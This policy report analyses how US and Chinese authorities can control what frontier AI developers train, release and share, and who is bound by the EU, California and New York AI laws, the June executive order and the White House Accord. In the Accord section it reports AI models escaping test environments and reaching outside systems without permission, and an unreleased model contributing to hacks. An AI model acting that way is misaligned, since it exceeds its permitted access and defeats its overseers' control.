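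The request about cryptography differed because it concerned research rather than a product. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei had given a similar account, and the NSA disputed such reports. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public.

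The statement is consistent with the companies refusing to pause, agreeing to something narrower, or slowing down without announcing it. There is no public sign of a formal order, and the NSA has no general power to license private research. It also lacked that power around 1980, when academics began publishing serious work on cryptography, and the result was a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. Export controls could stop a company from sending certain findings abroad or sharing them with foreign employees, but it would be much harder to use them to forbid American citizens from doing the mathematics.

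### Ordering a company to serve the government first

Unlike export controls, which can forbid a transaction, the Defense Production Act can require one. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Three of its powers matter most for AI.

The first is the priority order. When an agency attaches a rating to a contract, the supplier must fill it before unrated work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* describes. The president can also require a capable company to accept such a contract. Suppose Bexley is American and has promised a bank three months of computing time on 10,000 chips. If the Pentagon places a rated order for the same chips over the same period, Bexley must serve the Pentagon first, at a normal price, and the Act protects Bexley if the bank sues over the delay.

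The second power is allocation, which lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. Officials could tell a cloud company to reserve a third of its chips for defence work. Under the Commerce Department's rules, they could also cap the amount of a resource that goes to a particular use, which in principle might include the computing power for one training run. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that the resource is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Presidents have rarely used allocation since the Cold War, though the government did use it in 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country.

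A developer would probably sue if the government capped its AI training. Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and the developer could argue that officials were using it to prevent production. That argument would be weaker if the government really needed the chips for its own models, because the limit on the developer would then be a side effect.

The third power is to demand information, which was the basis for President Biden's reporting requirement. Trump cancelled the requirement but not the power, so a president could probably bring back the reports without waiting for Congress. If a treaty required countries to report large training runs, this might be the quickest way for the United States to comply.

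Hegseth threatened to issue a priority order, but it is doubtful how far he could have enforced it. The rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms, and that a model retrained without them was a different product. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the existing model, and that a seller's moral objections are not ordinary terms of sale. Since Hegseth never issued the order, nobody knows which argument a court would have accepted. The penalties are also mild compared with those under export law. Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, though a judge could also order the company to comply.

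Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and a later law extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The August text of a stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension. The president signed the stopgap law in early September, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives its end date as 11 December. The Act's extension appears to have the same end date, which would leave it in force on 5 December with less than a week left. The administration was still relying on the Act on 8 October, when the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

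The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the Act by five years. If Congress misses the December deadline, the powers over priority orders and allocation would lapse again, but a few provisions are permanent. One lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Developers that wanted to slow down together might find this provision more useful than any of the compulsory powers.

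### Taking the company

The Act's original Title II let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. This is a serious problem for Spencer Ackerman's plan to nationalise AI companies under the Act, because he would need that power. Even when it existed, the government had to pay for the property it requisitioned.

A president might try to seize a company without a statute. Harry Truman did so in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could not take the mills on his own authority, even in wartime. His power had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and Congress had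 decided in 1947 against giving the government this kind of power.

Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, least when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has not addressed the matter. A president who seized an AI developer would presumably argue that Congress has not addressed the matter, since no statute mentions frontier models. The company would reply that Congress deliberately let the requisition power expire. Under *Youngstown*, the company would probably win, though a court might hesitate if officials told it that an attack was coming.

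The government still has one old seizure power, under section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the conscription law. The president may place compulsory orders for goods that the armed forces need, and if a company refuses, the government may take possession of its plant and run it, for fair compensation. Congress had factories and mines in mind in 1948, so a court would have to decide whether a data centre is a plant and whether a trained model is an article the law covers. Officials would also have to show that Congress had approved the purchase for military use. The power is a starting point, but it looks too uncertain to be the basis of a national AI programme. A new statute would be much safer, and Congress might pass one quickly in an emergency.

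Even with legal authority to seize a developer, the government would have to pay for what it took. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts usually set this at fair market value, the amount a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a model's expected military value to the government would not increase the compensation.

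OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion. At that value, taking all of it would cost about 29 times the Pentagon's request for its AI Arsenal:

$852 billion ÷ $29.5 billion ≈ 29

If the Treasury borrowed the whole sum at 4 percent, interest would be about $34 billion a year, also more than the Arsenal request. By late September OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and seizing it at that price would cost $548 billion more than in March.

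A court would not simply adopt either figure, because a funding round sets the price of only the few shares that new investors buy, and multiplying that price by all the shares gives only a rough value for the company. Courts also generally ignore changes in value that the planned taking itself causes, so officials could not threaten OpenAI for six months and then pay the reduced price. OpenAI rents nearly all of its computing power, so for $852 billion the government would get leases rather than data centres. The researchers could also leave.

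A temporary takeover would be cheaper. After the Second World War, courts decided many cases in which the government had occupied factories and other businesses for a few years, and they based payment on something like rent. If a court set a fair return at 8 percent a year, controlling OpenAI for a year would cost the government about $68 billion. The 8 percent is an assumption, but Congress could afford a sum of roughly that size.

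The government's cheapest option might be to take a copy of the model's weights. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, so the government would probably owe compensation. But if OpenAI kept its own copy and went on selling access, and the government's copy never leaked, the company's loss could be a small fraction of $852 billion. An army that wanted to use the model but not run a software business would have little reason to buy the rest of the company.

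Copying also weakens the protection that *Youngstown* gives. Truman held the steel mills for 55 days, and the owners got them back when he lost in court. A court could order officials to delete a copy of the weights, but by then they might have used it for weeks, and the company could never be certain that no other copy existed.

### What the government has shown it can do

The events of 2026 cover the four decisions unevenly.

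| Decision | What the government did | For how long | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | Reportedly asked two companies to pause cryptography research; they announced no pause | Unknown | No known order |
| Who holds the weights | Nothing publicly known | None | Export controls could probably stop weights going abroad; seizure would need a statute and compensation |
| When to release | Asked OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6 | From late June until July | A request, with export controls as an implied threat |
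| Who may use a model | Barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both offline for everyone | 18 days | An export-control letter that no court reviewed |

Washington can therefore quickly interrupt the release or use of a model for a few weeks. It could perhaps do so for longer, since the June letter had no end date, but a longer ban would have given a judge time to rule on the legal theory behind it, which many export lawyers doubted. The government has not yet shown that it can dictate a training run or seize a model's weights.

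Anthropic also had unusual reasons to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted the sale. A developer with less to lose might have sued in the first week. If the government lost that case, its informal requests would lose much of their force. The United States would then need a new law before it could promise other countries that its companies would withhold a model.

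## How far the Chinese state directs its AI firms

Beijing has many ways to stop an AI company from doing something, and it has used several since 2025, but Chinese companies still seem to choose most of what they train and publish. American officials often treat these companies as extensions of the Chinese government. On 19 October 2026 the US government ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove its software, because officials feared that federal data could reach China, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). If the state fully controlled the companies, a treaty would not have to bind them separately, since Beijing's promise would cover whatever they did.

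### Who owns the developers

| Developer and models | Owners | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, who controls it, and outside investors | Liang's hedge fund until 2026, then private and state-backed investors |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Foreign investment firms, founders and staff | Advertising on its video apps |
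| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Founders and private investors | Venture capital and technology companies, including Alibaba |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM) | Shareholders in Hong Kong | Venture capital, local government funds and a share sale |
| MiniMax | Shareholders in Hong Kong | Venture capital, technology companies and a share sale |

None of these companies appears to have a state majority owner, though the national AI fund has voting rights in DeepSeek. Officials can also get special rights through a tiny stake. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The other two can outvote that director unless the subsidiary's rules provide a veto. Officials have mostly used such stakes to supervise news and video businesses.

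The Communist Party expects any company with at least three party members to have a party branch. In a private company, the branch can watch managers and tell them what officials want. It has no legal power to approve a training run or a release, though managers might still find its advice hard to ignore.

### What the tools let officials decide

Chinese officials can block an AI release inside China by refusing to register it. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must normally test the model's answers, including those on politics, and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules also cover training data, but they do not apply to models that a company keeps for its own research, so they give officials no general power over training.

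The regulator can also change products that are already on sale. ByteDance told users that its Doubao chatbot would drop a feature for creating AI personas on 15 July 2026, and Alibaba issued a similar notice. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) explains that new rules on human-like AI were about to take effect. These rules apply to every provider, so this was strict regulation rather than officials running a company.

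Data reviews let officials inspect a company and could lead them to order changes in how it handles information. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the regulator investigated the two companies in September 2026 after Anthropic alleged that they had passed users' queries to its Claude models. Anthropic said some of the queries contained information about military sites, according to ynet's *Storm in China* (2026). *China Investigates DeepSeek and Moonshot* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives.

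This case counts against the view that the companies are arms of the state. A state agency would presumably not send Chinese military information to an American competitor, and the regulator seems to have acted only after Anthropic published its allegations. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba was not the focus of the investigation, even though Anthropic had accused it of a larger campaign to extract answers from Claude. The regulator was apparently more concerned about Chinese data leaving the country than about Chinese companies learning from an American model.

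The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Its wording is broad enough that an agency could plausibly demand users' data or a copy of a model's weights. No such demand to an AI developer has become public, but this is weak evidence that none has been made, because the law also requires people to keep intelligence work secret.

Officials influence training partly through rewards. Chinese cities compete to attract developers, and Lawfare gives the example of Beijing's 2026 vouchers for computing power. The Cairo Review describes state-owned companies building more computing capacity and a national plan for the government to buy computing services and monitor capacity across the country. A startup that depends on subsidised computing power has much more reason to train the models officials want than Alibaba, which owns a large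 cloud business.

Limits on chip purchases affect training more directly. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier the newspaper had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but that DeepSeek had repeated technical problems with them and went back to Nvidia's for training.

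The government also restricts foreign travel by AI staff. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission to travel abroad. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in Huang (2026), *Afraid They Will All Run to America?*. The restrictions are not a blanket ban, but officials expect to add more names, according to Wu (2026), *Ever Wider! China's Exit Controls on AI and Chip Talent*. Since 15 September, regulations have also allowed officials to stop citizens from leaving if they broke export-control rules in a way that might endanger China's technological security. Travel limits make it harder for a founder to escape other government orders by moving abroad, though they don't determine what a company trains.

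Moving abroad may not free an AI company from Chinese state control. Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also investigated whether Manus and other startups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

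### Permission to send a model abroad

In the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce discussed tougher export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Straits Times reported that the controls might cover the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and that officials had talked about treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as a national-security offence. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials also considered limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use the models as a service.

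The draft that China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to the national catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Even before the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before selling any of this technology abroad, licensing it for use there or coming under foreign ownership. The outright bans would cover AI agents that serve national defence and models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

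Most ordinary business would be easier. The ministry set out the treatment of restricted models in Xie and Huang (2026), *Ministry of Commerce Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue*:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app or online interface | No export control |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence |
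| Publishes its technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Installs it on other servers abroad | Export control applies |

Technology that is already public would be exempt. The Chinese ministry is mainly concerned with the technology itself leaving the country, whereas Washington's June order against Anthropic cut off customers who never received the model's weights.

A social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. It also said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual", as translated in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek.

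Even a near-automatic licence would give the ministry a chance to learn of a release before it happened. It would also give officials an existing procedure to build on if they later wanted to stop a dangerous model.

### Why Beijing leaves companies room

An essay in the Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" rather than nationalization. Beijing can already influence companies in so many ways that it has little need to own them, and a takeover could drive away the engineers who make them useful. A laboratory that had to satisfy several layers of bureaucracy might also fall behind, even with plenty of state computers. Beijing would be more likely to take harder measures if, for example, a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if leading developers moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, according to the essay, it would probably tighten licences and issue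 direct instructions before formally seizing a company.

The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect in May 2025, promises private companies equal treatment and protects their property. This fits the view that the state steers its AI firms rather than commands them, but the same law puts work on the private economy under the Communist Party's leadership. A company would be taking a risk if it relied on the law to challenge a national-security order in court.

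Companies' decisions about releasing their best models are better evidence of independence. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the first decision was probably commercial, because Alibaba can earn money by hosting a closed model on its own cloud. If so, one of China's largest developers changed its release policy twice in a year for business reasons.

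Companies also had some say over the October draft. The ministry said it had listened to the main ones beforehand, according to ifeng's *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026). The draft was milder than the options officials had discussed in the summer, though this doesn't prove that the companies changed anyone's mind. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes the general approach as "the government sets the stage, the market operates", according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. That sounds like an official ideal, but it fits what happened to Qwen.

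### Work for the military

The evidence on military work is mixed. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, now Z.ai, saying the company had helped modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu disputed this. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence agencies, and that military procurement records mentioned it more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify all of this.

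On 8 September 2026, American agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using answers from American models on a large scale to train their own, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies said this could strengthen China's military and its ability to launch cyberattacks. Sputnik quotes the Chinese foreign ministry, which rejected such accusations as smears. Even if the agencies are right, what the companies did might benefit the armed forces without the companies working for them.

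An essay in The Cairo Review, however, finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with Anthropic, whose engineers work inside the NSA. The word "deeply" does not rule out smaller contracts.

Procurement records that mention DeepSeek need careful reading because the company publishes its models' weights. An army unit can download a model and pay another company to install it, and the tender will mention DeepSeek even if nobody there knows about the project. A contract with DeepSeek itself, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model for a weapon, would be much stronger evidence that the company works with the military. It is safe to assume that the Chinese military uses these models, but the public evidence that their developers work closely with it is weaker.

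### Weights that nobody can recall

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Once weights are published, both Alibaba and Beijing have less control over the models.

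Suppose Bexley is a Chinese company and publishes a model's weights on Monday. On Thursday a ministry discovers that the model is unusually good at breaking into power stations. The ministry can order Bexley to remove the download, close its online service and cancel the next version. But a bank in Brazil and a criminal group in Russia already have copies, which the ministry could have prevented only by acting before the weights were published.

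Compliance Week expects open release to be the hardest decision for Chinese regulators. Webster points out that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware, so governments could still pressure the cloud companies that host them. But only governments where the computers are located have that power, and a smaller model may run on equipment that nobody monitors.

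Webster argues that Beijing could stop open releases, by legal or other means, but has so far judged the risk acceptable. Open models win Chinese companies foreign users and investment, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Officials probably do not fear that dissidents will use them to organise a revolt, because China already monitors its internet closely. People in Silicon Valley estimate that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the American frontier, so officials may also expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release.

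That plan depends on noticing the danger in time. A joint American and British evaluation found Chinese models well behind on hacking, but the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Chinese models could also catch up. Webster expects Beijing to restrict open releases only when it cannot otherwise reduce the security risks and they outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. According to The Straits Times, Chinese lawyers at a roundtable in May 2026 proposed simple registration for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or a limit to domestic use, for the most sensitive models.

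### What Beijing could deliver to a treaty partner

Beijing could probably stop a particular Chinese company more reliably than Washington could stop an American one. If the company resisted, officials could withhold registration, cut off subsidised computing or keep its founder in the country, and the company would have little hope of winning in court. A Chinese order could also last as long as the leadership wanted, whereas Washington lifted its June order against Anthropic within weeks.

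Beijing would find it harder to enforce a limit that applied to every developer all the time. Local officials want successful AI companies in their cities and might overlook a training run that the central government had promised to prevent. The investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot also suggests that the regulator can miss what leading companies are doing. If Beijing did not know that the two companies were sending user data to Anthropic, it might not know about an unusually large training run either, unless it monitored the computers directly.

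Outsiders could check some Chinese promises more easily than others. If Beijing agreed that its companies would stop publishing the weights of powerful models, anyone could see a breach online, although it could not be undone. Breaking a promise to limit training, or to keep a model away from the army, would leave no public trace.

The public also learns far more from American disputes, as the open argument over Fable 5 showed. In China, an account linked to state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, and neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions about the summer meetings. Limits on foreign travel make an engineer who knew of a violation less likely to tell anyone abroad.

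Beijing's reputation for controlling its companies could hurt it. If a Chinese company secretly broke a treaty limit, other governments might assume that Beijing had allowed it, and Beijing would find it hard to prove that it hadn't known.

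## Whom the AI laws and pledges now in force bind

A foreign government that wanted something firmer from Beijing or Washington than informal pressure would look for published rules. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on powerful AI models, and the Trump administration has added an executive order and a pledge signed by six companies. Almost all of these rules apply to companies.

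| Instrument | Who must comply | Main duties | Largest penalty | Government developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Document the model; if it is among the most powerful, also test it and reduce its risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covered if they put a model on the market; military and national-security systems are excluded |
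| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Federal laboratories are out of California's reach |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Federal laboratories are out of New York's reach |
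| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies; companies may volunteer | Set up government testing before release | None | No duty to test their own models |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None | Not covered |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only one of the five that lets officials order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. It applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers must generally keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

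These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, postpones many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027. It does not change the dates for general-purpose models.

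If Bexley had revenue of $30 billion a year, the Commission could fine it up to $900 million. California could fine it $1 million for a violation, about 18 minutes of its revenue. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it recalled, although a recall would do little about weights that anyone can download. The Commission cannot stop a training run in Texas, but a company that expected to lose its European customers might reconsider the run.

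Unlike a pledge, the EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they agree to it. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it still had to obey those rules.

The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the operator is public or private. If Bexley builds a targeting system for an army using the same model it sells to European hospitals, the targeting system is exempt, but Bexley must still meet the general-purpose rules for the model. Those rules would not apply to a separate model that Bexley trained for the army and never put on the market.

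So the exemption depends more on a system's purpose than on its owner, and a government laboratory can fall under the Act. The Act defines a "provider" to include public authorities that put a model on the market, even for free. One civilian example is Apertus, an open model released in 2025 by Swiss public universities and a national computing centre. Its developers said they had taken the Act's transparency rules into account, though Switzerland is not in the EU. An intelligence agency that kept its model to itself would not need to consider those rules.

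### California, New York and the fight over state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

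Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and no official can use the law to block a release. It mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable. This improves on a pledge, but because each company writes its own plan, the law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's version allowed fines of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations, but Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million.

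Neither state could apply its law to a federal laboratory, because under the US Constitution a state generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress consents. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A Pentagon contract could therefore excuse a private company from some of its duties under the California law, at least for the work under that contract.

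The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Congress could override state laws directly, and in June it looked as if it might try. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. ArcaMax reported that the draft would have suspended state laws on how companies develop models but not laws on how people use them. That would have weakened state control over training, which officials already find hardest to influence.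 Congress has not passed the draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that none of the three main federal proposals now overrides stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift".

### The June order and its secret framework

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June instructs officials but does not bind companies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing scheme. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

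Those partners may get a model well before the public does. If Bexley planned to give its model to 20 banks and power companies on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 July, the government could start testing on 2 May, 30 days before the partners got it. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. CGTN (2026) reported that the industry had asked for 14 days.

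The order rules out turning this scheme into a compulsory licence. But it preserves every power agencies already had under other laws, so it did not prevent the Fable 5 directive ten days later.

On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. Public knowledge of the framework comes largely from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) and other reporting based on unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

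Open-weight models seem to be outside the scheme. That is odd if the purpose is safety, because nobody can recall these models once they are released, and they include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The exclusion may also do little for American open-weight developers, because some fear customers will prefer a closed model that appears to have the government's approval.

Another reported rule would limit employees' use of their company's model while the government tests it. If that is accurate, companies that volunteer give up some control over internal use as well as over the release date. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before it is sold. Nolan notes that an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for recent hacks of outside systems.

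Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, structure and operating details. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies.

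Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to stay just below the threshold. It is less clear why the public can't know whether open-weight models are covered. Like the 28 groups, a foreign government could not tell which American models the US government had promised to test, or whether any developer had skipped the tests.

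### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, covers more of a company's work than the June order does, but has no penalty either. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep the model from breaking into other systems.
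2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The concern about models breaking into systems came from experience. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and reached outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading laboratories already had many of the recommended controls, which had not always worked. For that reason, an outside auditor might be the most useful part of the Accord, if the auditor has enough access and the company acts on the findings.

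The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's account of them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, no deadline requires the auditors to finish; a company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

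Other laws might still punish a signatory that broke its pledge. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the commission's chairman would help lead that task force. Shareholders in a listed company can also sue if it misleads them about something important. But those laws punish misleading statements, so a company that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably not be punished. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers never signed the Accord.

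### What the bills in Congress would let a regulator stop

The Accord raises the possibility of turning its measures into law. Three proposals in Congress would go well beyond those measures. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, but they differ in which decisions would fall under the regulator's authority.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would test the models |
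|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A model it finds dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The release of any covered model that lacks its approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Unsafe releases, capability growth above a set rate, and in effect fully automated AI research | Government evaluators inside the companies |

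Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company that has to wait would face the same outcome either way, but a licensing statute would at least specify who decides and give a rejected developer something to challenge in court.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to a treaty. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the "inputs" to development, which presumably include computing power. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, the United States could use this power to implement the cap without passing another law. The other two bills, at least as Hashim and colleagues describe them, apply mainly when a model is released.

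The bill would also add civil penalties and let states adopt stricter rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but the bill's weakness is that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, which Hashim and colleagues reasonably call a very long wait.

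None of the three will pass soon. The current Congress ends in early January, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It is also the only one with formal Republican support, from a single backer.

### Whether the bills would cover a government laboratory

The clearest evidence comes from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised. Suppose the NSA used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model on its own computers, and only its own analysts used it. Four features of the July text make it unlikely that the NSA would have had any duties:

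- A frontier developer is "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", an odd description of a spy agency.
- The model must be one that people offer or use in that commerce.
- Most of the duties start when a developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The NSA could easily spend that much, but it lives on appropriations, not sales.
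- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

SB 53 has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. A private contractor running a government laboratory would be a harder case under the July text, because it would have revenue and operate in commerce. It could argue that the exclusion covers its government work, and a court might agree.

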